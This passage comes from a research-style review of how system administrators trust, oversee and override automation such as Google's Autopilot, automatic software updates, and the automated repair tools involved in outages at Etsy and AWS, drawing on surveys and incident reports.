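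Google then made Autopilot the default for all new jobs and for existing small jobs (with a combined limit of up to about ten machines). It told owners well in advance and let them opt out. This increased adoption with "practically no user backlash", which suggests that few owners objected strongly. It doesn't show that the others had studied the dashboard. The developers needed owners' explicit consent to use Autopilot on large, high-priority jobs, so an owner's decision to use it there is better evidence of trust.

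By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48 percent of the computing resources used across Google. That figure includes both jobs whose owners chose Autopilot and jobs that got it by default, in unclear proportions. Rzadca and colleagues say in one place that Autopilot was already the default for new jobs, and in another that owners still had to opt in but Google was changing this. Among batch jobs, Autopilot's share was 88 percent by processor use. Rzadca and colleagues guess that engineers liked not having to specify limits for those jobs, which suggests convenience more than trust. Google also charges its teams for the resources they reserve, so owners had a financial reason to accept lower limits.

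They also had good evidence that Autopilot worked. Rzadca and colleagues compared 5,000 jobs of each type over a month. They counted a day as seriously affected if memory limits caused a job to lose at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was more.

| How the job got its memory limit | Average share of memory unused | Seriously affected days, all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, strictly enforced | 60% | 807 |
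| By hand, loosely enforced | 46% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simple statistics | 31% | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 98 |

The groups may have differed in other ways, since some owners might have kept manual limits because Autopilot did badly on their jobs. To reduce this problem, the researchers also followed 500 jobs as they moved to Autopilot. The average share of unused memory fell from 75 percent in the month before the move to 20 percent in the month after. The number of days on which a job had any memory crash fell from 348 to 48. This sample includes only jobs that moved successfully, although the researchers say most did.

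### The overrides that remained

Owners could limit Autopilot without switching it off. They could set upper and lower bounds, change how many crashes to allow, or choose its method. They could also replace its calculation with their own. Some teams had spent years refining programs that decided how many tasks to run, and others knew of a better predictor of load than past use. The load on a file server, for instance, depends mainly on the total size of its files.

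Google let teams supply their own formulas to Autopilot, which carried out the resulting changes. Within three months, Autopilot was using such formulas to manage 13 percent of the company's computing resources.

This looks like a workaround that the supplier decided to support. The teams behind the 13 percent had automated the decision themselves, some of them before Autopilot existed, so the figure is not evidence of resistance to automation. They trusted Autopilot to apply a limit but preferred their own way of calculating it. A record showing only that Autopilot was on would hide this distinction.

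One group blamed Autopilot when its job began to run out of memory. A few weeks later it found the real cause, a rare bug that made the program write to the wrong part of memory. Autopilot's tighter memory limits had exposed the bug, which the old, generous limits had hidden. The group distrusted Autopilot too much in this case, but its suspicion was reasonable because a few jobs did need special Autopilot settings, and the symptoms were the same. Rzadca and colleagues do not say whether the group turned Autopilot off in the meantime, so the case doesn't show whether surprises lead people to do that.

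Automatic limits can also camouflage a fault, as Bainbridge described in process plants. In one example, a memory leak in a new release made its tasks use more and more memory. They began crashing when they hit their manual limit at about half past five. The monitoring system alerted the engineer on call, who did not manage to raise the limit until half past seven. The Autopilot paper argues that Autopilot would have raised it earlier and given the team more time to find the leak. That may be so, but the crashes also drew attention to the leak. In an internal survey, most users preferred strict limits for jobs they managed by hand, and the paper notes that such limits reveal leaks sooner.

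### Overseeing instead of approving

Few of Autopilot's users would have had time to approve each of its changes. Among 10,000 jobs with manual limits, people made 334 changes in a month. At the authors' estimate of half an hour each, those changes took 167 hours, or about one person's working month. Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times more often per job, so if someone had to spend even five minutes approving each change, the tool would create far more work than it saved. For most jobs, the practical choice was between letting Autopilot act within bounds and keeping a manual limit that was usually too high.

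Weyns and colleagues surveyed practitioners around the world for *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022). Self-adaptation is a research term for systems that change themselves as conditions change, so it covers much more than data centres. They concluded that industry and researchers should work together on rigorous ways to ensure that such systems are trustworthy. They also wanted to move people from "in the loop", where a person performs part of each adaptation, to "on the loop", where the person oversees the system to make sure it deserves trust.

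*Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022) states that people who take part in every adaptation become a bottleneck. It also lists opportunities that practitioners thought industry was missing, with autonomous operation mentioned ten times, automatic scaling eight times, and human-machine interaction once.

These numbers do not fit well with the claim that administrators would rather see what a system is doing than have it do the work. But the practitioners were naming missed opportunities, not choosing between visibility and autonomy, and they might have left out things their tools already did well. People who design adaptive systems may also be keener on autonomy than the administrators on call.

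Having people oversee a tool instead of approving its changes removes the bottleneck, but it brings back the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described. Autopilot's developers relied partly on alarms and on being able to reverse a release, so that nobody had to watch every job. Someone overseeing thousands of jobs needs such alarms to know when to intervene, and so has to trust the monitoring as well as the tool.

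## Automatic software updates: delay, staging and switching off, 2007 to 2026

An automatic update changes the program itself, whereas Autopilot and the index tuner adjust the conditions in which a program runs. The supplier writes the update without having seen the administrator's systems, and the administrator can rarely inspect the code. Some updates, usually called patches, close vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can use to break in. Others add features or fix ordinary bugs, and many do several of these at once.

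Software updates keep arriving and some break things, so nearly every administrator has had to decide what to leave automatic after a bad one. Updates are therefore useful for testing the claim that administrators switch automation off after a surprise.

### Who the researchers asked

For *Staged Deployment in Mirage, an Integrated Software Upgrade Testing and Distribution System* (2007), Crameri, Knežević and colleagues surveyed 50 administrators online through professional groups and a Serbian web forum. They mainly wanted to show the need for Mirage, a system they were building to release updates gradually, and acknowledged that the survey was not statistically rigorous.

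A decade later, Li, Rogers and colleagues (2019), in *Keepers of the Machines*, surveyed 102 administrators in the United States and interviewed 17, nearly all of whom had also taken the survey. Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues (2020), in *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources*, interviewed seven people at companies with offices in Germany and then surveyed 67 administrators, mostly in Europe. The largest survey, *Not as easy as just update* (2024), collected answers in 2021 from 220 administrators, more than half of them in North America.

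*An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 17 practitioners at three organisations that looked after healthcare computers in an Australian state. The practitioners had an average of 22 years of experience.

All five studies rely on what administrators say they do. The surveys also recruited heavily through forums and mailing lists, so the respondents are probably keener than most administrators to read advice online. *Not as easy as just update* mentions one study that tracked actual installations, on 774 computers at a single company over three years. Updates there took from ten minutes to several years to reach a machine.

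### From the announcement to the last machine

An administrator first has to learn that an update exists. Respondents to Li and colleagues' survey typically used five kinds of source, most often security advisories (80 of 102) and vendor messages (72). Administrators who let a program update itself can skip this step, but they may not discover the change until something stops working.

Many administrators then look at what has happened to other people, which is possible only if someone else has already installed the update. Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues, in *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?*, studied how administrators share patch information in an online community. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) follows two Microsoft patches released with no known problems. Community reports then revealed problems, which led to several further fixes and new official guidance. At one of the Australian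 organisations, a warning on a security forum about a patch that affected printers gave staff time to limit the disruption.

Administrators then test the update, if they have somewhere to do it. In 2007, half of Crameri and colleagues' 50 respondents had a test environment, but only four used identical machine configurations there, and 48 percent had encountered problems that got past initial testing. In *Not as easy as just update*, 36 percent had a dedicated test environment and 12 percent did no testing at all.

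Tiefenau and colleagues asked whether problems after installation were only a minor concern because they were infrequent. Fifty-five percent agreed, and answers did not differ significantly between people who tested updates and people who didn't. Testing may do little good, or people may test where they expect trouble and so end up with about as much of it as everyone else.

Many administrators instead test updates on live machines through a staged release. They install the update on a small group, wait, and move on to the next group if nothing goes wrong. Forty-three of Li and colleagues' 102 respondents worked this way, as did about half of those in *Not as easy as just update*.

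The Australian organisations updated desktop computers in groups of 10, 30 and 60 percent. They did no separate testing because they lacked the resources. Suppose one organisation had 10,000 desktops and a patch stopped one in every 100 from printing. The first group would include about ten of the affected computers. If one of their users complained before the second group was updated, the organisation could stop the rollout before it reached the other 90 or so.

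The first group has to be chosen carefully. Twenty-two of Li and colleagues' respondents began with less important machines and ten with volunteers' computers. Volunteers are good at reporting faults, but their computers may not resemble everyone else's. One interviewee usually picked servers at random but avoided the busiest ones and any that nobody was using, since problems would not show up on an idle server.

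Mirage was designed to choose the first machines more systematically. Crameri and colleagues give the example of a new version of the MySQL database that crashed PHP, a language for building websites, on machines where PHP had been set up to work with MySQL. If the first group contained no such machine, the update would look safe. Mirage sorts machines into clusters with similar software and settings, then tries the update on at least one machine in each cluster. In simulations, this reduced the testing users had to do while still getting the update to a large share of machines quickly.

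Administrators differ greatly in how long they wait to install updates. One of Li and colleagues' respondents installed updates on unimportant machines and let them "bake for 1+ months". When Tiefenau and colleagues asked how long an update took to reach every system after its release, 30 people said a week or less and nine said more than a month. Li and colleagues were concerned that administrators often updated production machines last, even though attackers and other outsiders can often reach those machines directly.

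Administrators try to avoid interrupting people when they update the remaining machines. Thirteen of the 17 American interviewees kept to a predictable schedule, and 12 installed updates outside working hours.

Some problems appear only after an update is installed. In Li and colleagues' survey, 56 people said they learned of problems from users or clients, while 21 mentioned monitoring. To deal with a bad update, 48 uninstalled it and 35 went back to a backup or snapshot, a saved copy of the system. Either remedy can reopen the vulnerability that the update closed. Rolling back can also be a lot of work. One Australian interviewee recalled months in which his organisation had to roll back 20, 30 or 40 servers, which could mean restoring each one completely.

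In *Not as easy as just update*, only 22 percent of respondents said they would immediately uninstall a patch that caused an error, while 77 percent said they would investigate the cause and extent of the problem. These results may be consistent with the earlier survey, which asked people to describe how they handled problems, because someone who investigates first may still uninstall the patch later.

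### What a week's delay is worth

Suppose an administrator at an online retailer has to choose between installing an update on all her servers today and waiting a week. The numbers here are illustrative. The update has a 5 percent chance of being faulty, which would cost the company $20,000 in lost sales and repairs. (Five percent is also the median failure rate that Crameri and colleagues' respondents estimated for upgrades in general. The mean was 8.6 percent.) If she waits, other people's reports and the supplier's corrections will reduce that risk to 1 percent. But there is a 0.2 percent chance that attackers will use the unpatched vulnerability to break in during the week, which would cost $300,000.

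If she installs the update today, the expected cost is 5 percent of $20,000, or $1,000. If she waits, it is 1 percent of $20,000 plus 0.2 percent of $300,000, or $200 + $600 = $800. Waiting is $200 cheaper, but several changes would make installing today the cheaper choice.

| Change to the illustrative numbers | Install today | Wait a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $800 |
| Chance of a break-in is 0.5% instead of 0.2% | $1,000 | $1,700 |
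| Waiting removes half the risk of a fault instead of four-fifths | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Chance of a faulty update is 3% instead of 5% | $600 | $720 |
| Easy rollback cuts the cost of a fault to $5,000 | $250 | $650 |

With the original numbers, waiting reduces expected losses from faults by $800 and raises expected losses from attacks by $600. These amounts would be equal if the chance of a break-in were about 0.27 percent. Hardly any administrator could tell 0.2 percent from 0.3 percent for her own company, so two sensible people could easily disagree about whether to wait.

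Easy rollback makes it less risky to install updates early. One of Tiefenau and colleagues' interviewees described his company's move from Solaris 10, an operating system that needed long interruptions for updates, to Solaris 11, which needed almost none and made it easy to go back. After the move, the company went from updating three times a year to once a week. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that some reluctance to update comes from the consequences of a mistake and would disappear if mistakes were easy to reverse.

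A staged release could be better than either choice. Suppose the retailer updates a tenth of its servers today and the rest tomorrow, and the first group reveals three in five faults, limiting each to a tenth of the damage. The expected cost of faults is then 5 percent of (0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $20,000), or $460. If the risk of attack is the same every day, one day's exposure adds about $86, for a total of about $546.

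According to *Not as easy as just update*, Beattie and colleagues built a fuller model of this trade-off in 2002 and found that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after its release. The right delay today depends on how fast attackers work.

An administrator may weigh the risks of patching differently from her employer. If a patch causes an outage, everyone knows who installed it, but it may take an investigation to connect a break-in with a week's delay. One of the German interviewees dreaded breaking the server that held his colleagues' code: "you look like an idiot, when you kill a git server". An administrator with this fear may delay a patch for longer than the risks justify.

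### The case against waiting

Attackers can also learn from a patch that a vulnerability exists, and study the patch to work out how to exploit it. *Not as easy as just update* cites research in which the volume of attacks on a vulnerability rose about 100,000-fold after public disclosure. Nurse's literature review, *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), cites a finding that attackers exploit a quarter of high-risk vulnerabilities on the day of publication. An administrator who installs the patch the next morning may then be too late, but waiting a week is much worse. If a known attack raised the retailer's weekly chance of a break-in to 2 percent, the expected cost of waiting would be $6,200.

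Some governments have set update timetables that leave little time for delay. Australia's cyber security agency recommends patching internet-facing services within two weeks, or within 48 hours if a working attack exists. In December 2021 its American counterpart, CISA, gave federal agencies six days to deal with a vulnerability in Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep logs.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that artificial intelligence will let attackers develop exploits very quickly once a patch is out. The paper recommends that organisations measure how long critical patches take to reach every affected machine and set a target for that time. Because careless releases can cause downtime, it also recommends working out which safeguards are critical and which survive through "bureaucratic inertia". An administrator who delays every patch by a week would find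 it hard to say whether that delay is a critical safeguard or the result of inertia.

People who favour prompt updates and people who delay them can each point to a disaster. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware left at least 45 hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service unable to use their computer systems. The National Audit Office found that basic precautions, including patching, could have prevented the attack or reduced its impact. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread outages. Nurse cites these outages as an example of why organisations are afraid to patch.

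Staged release protects a customer only from updates that follow the customer's staging settings. Security products often receive frequent small files describing the latest attacks, as well as occasional new versions of the program. An administrator who delays new versions by a week can still have all her machines fail at once if the supplier sends a faulty file directly to every customer. The supplier could stage those files too, or let customers delay them, but customers would then get protection against new attacks later.

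### Who gives permission

In *Not as easy as just update*, 60 percent of administrators described their patch deployment as mostly automated, 16 percent as fully automated and 5 percent as entirely manual. But 81 percent said that they or their team made the final decision to install, delay or refuse a patch. "Mostly automated" may therefore often mean that a person approves a patch and a tool then installs it.

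Li and colleagues' respondents were also happy to let software install updates. Sixty-four used a third-party tool to manage updates, 50 used their own scripts or programs, 44 had turned on automatic updates for some software, and 40 still did some of the work by hand. Most combined at least two of these methods. The use of home-made scripts may not reflect distrust, since one Australian interviewee complained of having hundreds of products and a tool that could patch only half of them.

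Dissanayake and colleagues report that, of 1,800 servers, a tool patched 1,200 automatically, staff oversaw the process on another 200, and staff patched 400 by hand. The researchers call these figures averages, but they may describe the servers of one interviewee, a patching lead who had exactly 1,800.

The staff had specific reasons for continuing to update the 400 by hand. Some systems could not be restarted during what one interviewee called an "ongoing mission", so staff had to ask the client when it would be safe. Old programs that suppliers no longer supported often needed a person who knew their quirks. The staff also handled emergency patches themselves, because these had to be installed within 48 hours and did not fit the usual schedule. A more reliable installer would not remove the need to ask a client for permission, though better information about the systems might make some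 of these decisions easier.

Every month, one interviewee exported the details of 1,800 servers into a 27-column spreadsheet and searched it for times when they could be patched. Many interviewees wanted software to help with this kind of scheduling, but some admitted that they resisted giving up their spreadsheets because they were used to them.

Sometimes an administrator wants to install an update but her employer won't let her. One of Li and colleagues' respondents expected to be fired for installing updates before convincing management. Another had to defend Windows updates to managers who thought them untrustworthy. Company policy can also require administrators to install updates by a deadline, which for one respondent was 5, 10 or 30 days, depending on the update's severity. Obstruction by management may be unusual, since only 18 percent in *Not as easy as just update* said that a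 manager or executive had a part in the final decision.

In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) analysed 132 delayed patches at two healthcare organisations. The causes included company policies and schedules, and the need to keep services running, so a late patch may not reflect an administrator's caution.

### After a bad update

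There is some evidence that ordinary computer users switch automation off after a surprise. Li and colleagues cite research by Mathur and Chetty, who found that bad experiences with automatic updates led Android users to disable them.

The clearest case among administrators is one of the 17 people Li and colleagues interviewed, who had stopped updating production machines because installing updates had come to cause more trouble than going without them. But the interviewee also described updating less often as a decision the business had made, and did not say whether the earlier updates had been automatic.

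The survey results suggest that this reaction is not typical. Of the 98 respondents who answered a question about bad updates, 96 had experienced them: 54 infrequently, 36 every few rounds of updates, and six in most rounds. The other two said they had not, and four more of the 102 respondents did not answer. Even if all six were among the 44 respondents who had automatic updates on for some software, the remaining 38 had experienced a bad update and still let some programs update automatically. They may, however, have turned automatic updates off for the program that caused the trouble.

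In an older study, Crameri and colleagues reported that 70 percent of their respondents refrained from installing an upgrade. Li and colleagues describe this as refusing updates, while *Not as easy as just update* describes it as delaying them. Delay, which is weaker evidence of resistance, seems more accurate because 90 percent of the same respondents performed upgrades at least once a month. Crameri and colleagues thought that damage from faulty upgrades might be one reason for holding back, but they did not report the respondents' own reasons.

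The surveys do not measure how many people switched off automatic updates because of a particular failure. Tiefenau and colleagues come closest to measuring the worry behind such a decision. Of their 67 respondents, 61 said that concerns about stability had at some time been an obstacle to an update, and 59 said the same of downtime. The concerns about stability may come from a bad experience with an earlier update, or just from knowing that a system is fragile.

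The Australian interviews describe a more measured response. When something goes wrong during automatic patching, for example when an application fails to start again after its server restarts, the staff switch the job to a semi-automatic mode. They log in to the machine and watch the tool while they look for the cause. For this reason they were watching more than 200 of the 1,800 servers, while the tool patched 1,200 others unsupervised. Dissanayake and colleagues do not say how long a server stayed in semi-automatic mode or whether the staff usually returned it to automatic patching.

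That is an override, but a much narrower one than stopping a configuration agent. It is also far more forgiving than the rule of the administrator who said he would drop any tool that failed once. It is practical too, because nobody could watch all 1,800 servers.

Administrators can now automate the waiting too. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports on a meeting on software supply chain security, where one participant described automatically delaying suppliers' updates for anything from a day to several weeks. The example was pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages and has a setting for the minimum age of a release. The participant wanted suppliers to find and fix the problems in a new release before their customers installed it. But some faults show up only in customers' own systems, so if everyone chose a seven-day delay, those faults would appear a week later.

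## What operators do when automation fails: incident studies, 2015 to 2026

Incident studies reconstruct particular failures from chat logs, typed commands and interviews, so unlike the surveys about updates, they can show someone deciding to stop a tool. Many of the people in these studies have the title of software engineer but do a system administrator's work during an outage.

Operators' decisions during an incident are hard to judge afterwards. Surfing Complexity (2026), a practitioner's blog, points out that a system is almost never completely down. It degrades, the damage can change quickly, and its severity at the time affects which repairs people will risk. Switching something off may therefore look reckless at first but overdue half an hour later.

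### One outage at Etsy

*Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015), a master's thesis at Lund University, examines how engineers dealt with a single outage at an online marketplace during a busy shopping period. The Morning Paper's summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), identifies the marketplace as Etsy and the date as 4 December 2014. Six minutes after Etsy's homepage team started a lunchtime session about the homepage's personalised feed, reports began to arrive that the feed was no longer appearing.

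Allspaw identified three rules of thumb that the engineers used to find the cause. They first looked for a recent software change that matched the symptoms. When they found none, they considered anything they could imagine contributing. They then chose the possibility that came most easily to mind because it resembled a recent event or an old one that had been hard to diagnose. When they changed software to repair the site, they relied more on colleagues' reviews than on automated tests, if they used the tests at all.

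That last habit may reflect time pressure as much as greater trust in people than in tools. Tests can be slow, and a colleague who has followed the incident can judge whether a change addresses the problem, which a general test cannot show.

Engineers who habitually look for recent changes could have difficulty with self-managing tools, which make changes all the time. They might overlook an index that a tuner built last night unless the tuner's changes appear in the same list as those made by people. Engineers who rely on what comes to mind could also suspect a tool that caused memorable trouble last month, even if it is not at fault this time. Allspaw studied one outage at one company and tested neither possibility.

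### Failures that engineers contained

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, named after a storm that delayed some participants' journeys home, describes a March 2017 meeting in New York where about 20 people compared failures. They came from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, whose researchers had already spent weeks observing the companies at work. Each company chose one failure to present, and in each case engineers had blocked or limited the damage before it became a full outage, so the report covers only successful rescues. The cases are also not fully independent of Allspaw's work, because Etsy took part and the report draws on his thesis.

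One team wanted to build a single test server using Chef, a configuration agent similar in purpose to Bcfg2. The version of the Apache web server in the team's software repository did not work with a new application, so somebody changed the build instructions to fetch the newest version. Because a default setting applied the upgrade to every machine, Chef began upgrading several hundred servers, and the new Apache failed to start.

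Chef staggered the upgrades at ten-minute intervals so that the servers would not all update at once. The site lost capacity gradually, so the engineers had to work out how many more machines it could lose while they looked for the cause. Some of their monitoring tools also needed Apache and failed with it. Restarting Apache worked, but clearing up all the effects took several hours. Meanwhile, the site kept running on only a few servers, which still had the old version because Chef's own update process had broken on them.

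Broken automation had saved the site, though it would also have kept security patches off those servers.

Another team ran a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test software. When it stopped responding, the engineers twice killed and restarted parts of it, but each time it improved only for a while. They then found errors pointing to a message server hosted by an outside provider. The provider's console showed the server as healthy, and the provider assured them that it was. They moved to a new message server anyway, and the build service recovered. They would normally have used the build service to make the move, but they had chosen another method in advance for when it was down.

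The remaining case shows that other software can stand between people and a machine even when they type commands. On one company's main server, even the simplest command took minutes. A program on the server recorded every command for auditors and later incident reviews, and each command had to wait while the program tried to write to the system log. The log was blocked because Logstash, a program that collected logs further down the line, had almost stopped accepting messages. The engineers considered this possibility only late in the incident, and the server started normally once they had killed Logstash.

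All these teams depended on automation and sophisticated monitoring on ordinary days. When something was broken or confusing, they went back to typed commands and raw logs, and treated their other tools as indirect or even opaque. This choice is better evidence about visibility than a stated preference, because they made it in a hurry with other tools at hand. It fits Haber's rule about unreliable black boxes. The engineers still used automation during incidents. One engineer assigned to kill runaway processes by hand soon wrote a script to find and kill them.

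### Two programs and an empty record

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) shows more clearly which automation people stopped and under what conditions it could be turned back on. The outage began late on 19 October 2025 in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains in detail how the automation failed.

Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of load balancers that distribute requests among servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which have to change whenever AWS adds capacity or hardware fails, so AWS automates the updates.

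A program called the Planner checks the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan that lists which ones should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so the others can continue if one fails. Before applying its plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. Afterwards, it deletes plans much older than its own.

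On 19 October one Enactor ran into unusual delays. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events is AWS's.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force for DynamoDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then gets held up | Idle | 99 |
| 2 | Still held up | Applies plan 130 | 130 |
| 3 | Applies plan 100, relying on its old check | Starts deleting old plans | 100 |
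| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 100 as out of date | None |

DynamoDB's domain name no longer resolved to any address. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying a later plan, so the automation could not repair the error. Running three Enactors protected AWS if one failed, but not if two ran at very different speeds.

Advisory mode would hardly have helped, because a person approving each plan would have seen nothing wrong with plan 100, which was correct when the Planner wrote it. The failure came from the order in which two programs acted. An Enactor that repeated its check just before each change would probably have prevented it.

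### Fourteen hours of repair

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. By 12:38 a.m., AWS engineers had identified its DNS records as the source of the problem. By 1:15 they had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery, and at 2:25 they finished restoring the records. AWS gives these times but not the engineers' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell what the engineers suspected first or how close they came to making a mistake.

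By then, automation in EC2, which rents out virtual machines, was also failing. An EC2 management program must check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers had to work out a remedy without making things worse, which fits Bainbridge's warning that taking over needs more than everyday skill. After several attempts, at 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. The leases were back by 5:28.

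New virtual machines could now start, but their network settings arrived late. As a result, the health checks for AWS's Network Load Balancer, which remove faulty equipment from service, kept failing healthy machines and then passing them, removing capacity and restoring it each time. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. The alternating results added load that slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity.

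At 9:36 a.m. the engineers disabled the automatic failover, which brought back all the healthy capacity and stopped the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., shortly after EC2 had recovered. For those four and a half hours, automatic failover would not have protected customers if a group of data centres had really failed. The engineers' choice is consistent with a rule in Google's *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering* that the riskiness of a remedy should scale with the severity of the outage.

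Self-repair also did harm in Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large datasets. When a Redshift machine's credentials expire, automation replaces the machine. No replacements could start that morning, so each repair got stuck halfway and left a customer's cluster unusable. Engineers stopped the backlog of repairs from growing at 6:45 a.m., but did not finish restoring the clusters until 4:05 the next morning.

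### Stopping a tool, taking its job away, and letting it back

After the outage, AWS disabled the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide, although they had failed in only one region. It said it would fix the race between the Enactors and add protections against incorrect plans before turning either tool back on. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer could remove when health checks failed.

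"Override" covers three different decisions. Operators may stop a tool temporarily to limit damage while they deal with a failure. They may withdraw its permission to do a job, with no plan to restore it. Or they may restore its permission after someone has repaired it or narrowed what it may do. Only withdrawing permission with no plan to restore it is plainly resistance to automation. Operators who make either of the other decisions may still want the tool to do the job, and they would have little reason to put effort into setting new limits for a tool nobody meant to use.

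AWS stopped the failover only temporarily, and the planned limit on lost capacity would add a condition to its return. The DNS automation is harder to classify, because AWS had only announced the conditions for its return. The stop could still have become a withdrawal, but that seems unlikely because AWS calls the automation crucial and there are so many records to maintain. However, a usage record from the days after the outage would have shown the automation off in every region, which would have looked like wholesale rejection.

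An older case at Google also began with routine cleanup. In an account from the company's book on site reliability engineering, someone reran an automated disk-erasing process, and it wiped almost all the machines in a content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of content close to users. Coding Blocks, a programming podcast, covers the incident under a warning about enabling "failure at scale".

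Both failures involved deleting things that were still in use, and stopping the tool afterwards could not bring them back. AWS could restore its DNS records within three hours, but the data on an erased disk has to be copied back from somewhere else. A limit set beforehand might help, such as a maximum number of machines per run or a delay like the minute in which Jeanette cancelled her backup.

Google continued to favor automation. The chapter that contains the story says the company has "a strong bias toward automation", partly because its services span the planet. It quotes the engineer Joseph Bironas, who argued that a company that relies on processes it cannot automate ends up feeding its machines with "the blood, sweat, and tears of human beings".

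None of these incidents clearly led administrators to stop using automation for good. That is some evidence against the claim that administrators permanently switch automation off after a surprise. However, companies of this size could not do the work by hand, so their behaviour is little evidence of what a small team that could would do. Incident reports are also a poor source on whether withdrawals last, because companies often write them within days or weeks, before anyone can tell.

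### How often people had to step in

The VOID, a public database of incident reports, provides more quantitative evidence. Its head, Courtney Nash, said in a talk on IT Revolution's site that its contents range from social media posts and status pages to long reviews. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) describes a search of more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing", "alert" and "retry storm" (when programs repeat failed requests so often that they overload the system). The search produced 459 reports, which Nash narrowed to 189.

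Each incident could then receive any combination of six labels. Four described automation's role: detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair, or helping to solve it. The other two covered whether people intervened manually and whether automation came up in the follow-up work. The October 2025 outage would probably get at least five labels, since automation caused it, monitoring detected part of it, automatic failover hindered recovery, engineers intervened, and AWS promised changes to its tools.

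People had to intervene 75 percent of the time, or in about 142 incidents if that is a share of the 189 reports. The VOID (2024) added in its press release that these situations were usually more complicated than those the automation was built for, and that automation sometimes made troubleshooting harder, for instance by cutting off access to logs.

In Nash's slides, the 75 percent is a share of incidents that involved automation, while the press release presents it as how often people must step in when automation does not work as intended. The difference matters because "alert" was one of the search terms. If a monitor detects a full disk and pages an engineer, who then clears it, the incident report could count as an automation incident that needed a person, although no automation failed.

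A larger problem is that incident reports seldom cover the failures that automation prevented. Suppose a self-healing tool meets 10,000 faults in a year and fixes 9,960 of them before any customer notices. The company publishes reports on the four worst of the other 40. People had to step in for three of these, and the tool fixed the fourth by itself, but late. People intervened in 75 percent of the published incidents, yet the tool needed help with at most 0.4 percent of all faults. Readers couldn't learn this from the reports, because a tool that failed half the time could produce the same four.

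AWS's public reports illustrate this imbalance. AWS lists one public summary of a major failure for each of the years 2023, 2024 and 2025, while its DNS automation alone makes frequent changes that nobody writes up. In Google's *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash complains that the industry talks a great deal about failures and too little about why things go well. She says things go well because experts prevent most incidents and resolve the rest. She may be right, but her database contains only reports of incidents that happened, so it cannot show how many were prevented by experts or by automation.

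Researchers can avoid some of this bias by choosing the incidents themselves. Maguire's *The Secret Lives of SREs* describes dissertation research on 62 cases of incident response at four organisations. The incidents ranged from minor disruptions to events that threatened an organisation's survival. Such a sample does not depend on what a company is willing to publish, but it still includes only cases where something went wrong. Evidence of prevented failures has to come from ordinary operation, such as the comparison of jobs at Google before and after Autopilot took over setting their limits.

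### Who answers for the result

Velasquez and colleagues point out that employers hold administrators responsible for failures. This suggests that an administrator might keep control even over a tool she trusts.

For the doctoral thesis *Towards Safe and Just Work Environments for System Administrators* at Delft University of Technology, Kaur (2023) reviewed research from 2008 to 2018, interviewed administrators about their work during the COVID-19 lockdown, and held focus groups about gender in the profession. Kaur writes that people rarely notice administrators' work while everything runs smoothly, but often blame them for security misconfigurations that lead to incidents such as data breaches.

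An administrator in that position has little to gain by giving a tool more freedom, because nobody will notice the outages it prevents, but people will ask who turned it on if it causes one. Kaur designed the interviews to study coordination and the focus groups to study gender. They establish that administrators have a motive to keep control, but they do not test whether blame makes people withhold permission.

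Fear of blame could also have the opposite effect and lead an engineer to leave a harmful tool running for too long. Suppose she disables automatic failover, as AWS's engineers did, and a group of data centres really does fail an hour later. The outage is then the result of her decision. If she leaves failover on and it removes healthy machines, she can blame the people who designed it. SNAFUcatchers note that people readily criticise a costly emergency decision even when it works, because the disaster it prevented never happened.

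What the organisation does to people after a failure may matter more. SNAFUcatchers distinguish blame, which attributes an outcome to a cause, from a sanction, which penalises a person. Many companies that call their reviews "blameless" are at most sanctionless, and even that is hard to keep up when losses are large. AWS's account attributes the failure to a race condition and names no employee, but it doesn't show how the company treated the people involved. A proper test would compare teams that use the same tool under different rules about penalties and record which mode each team chose, which none of these studies did.

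Public reports probably leave out many of the overrides that were mistakes, because admitting them invites blame. An engineer who prolonged an outage by switching off a tool that was working properly has good reason not to mention it, and her employer has little reason to publish it. Nash (2022), in *Tales from the VOID*, argued that searching for a single "root cause" can make people less likely to admit mistakes. According to SNAFUcatchers, reviews of the most expensive failures are sometimes little more than staged events where people read out vetted statements, and the public versions are "pale and stale" compared with what insiders know.

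## Language-model assistants in operations and security teams, 2023 to 2026

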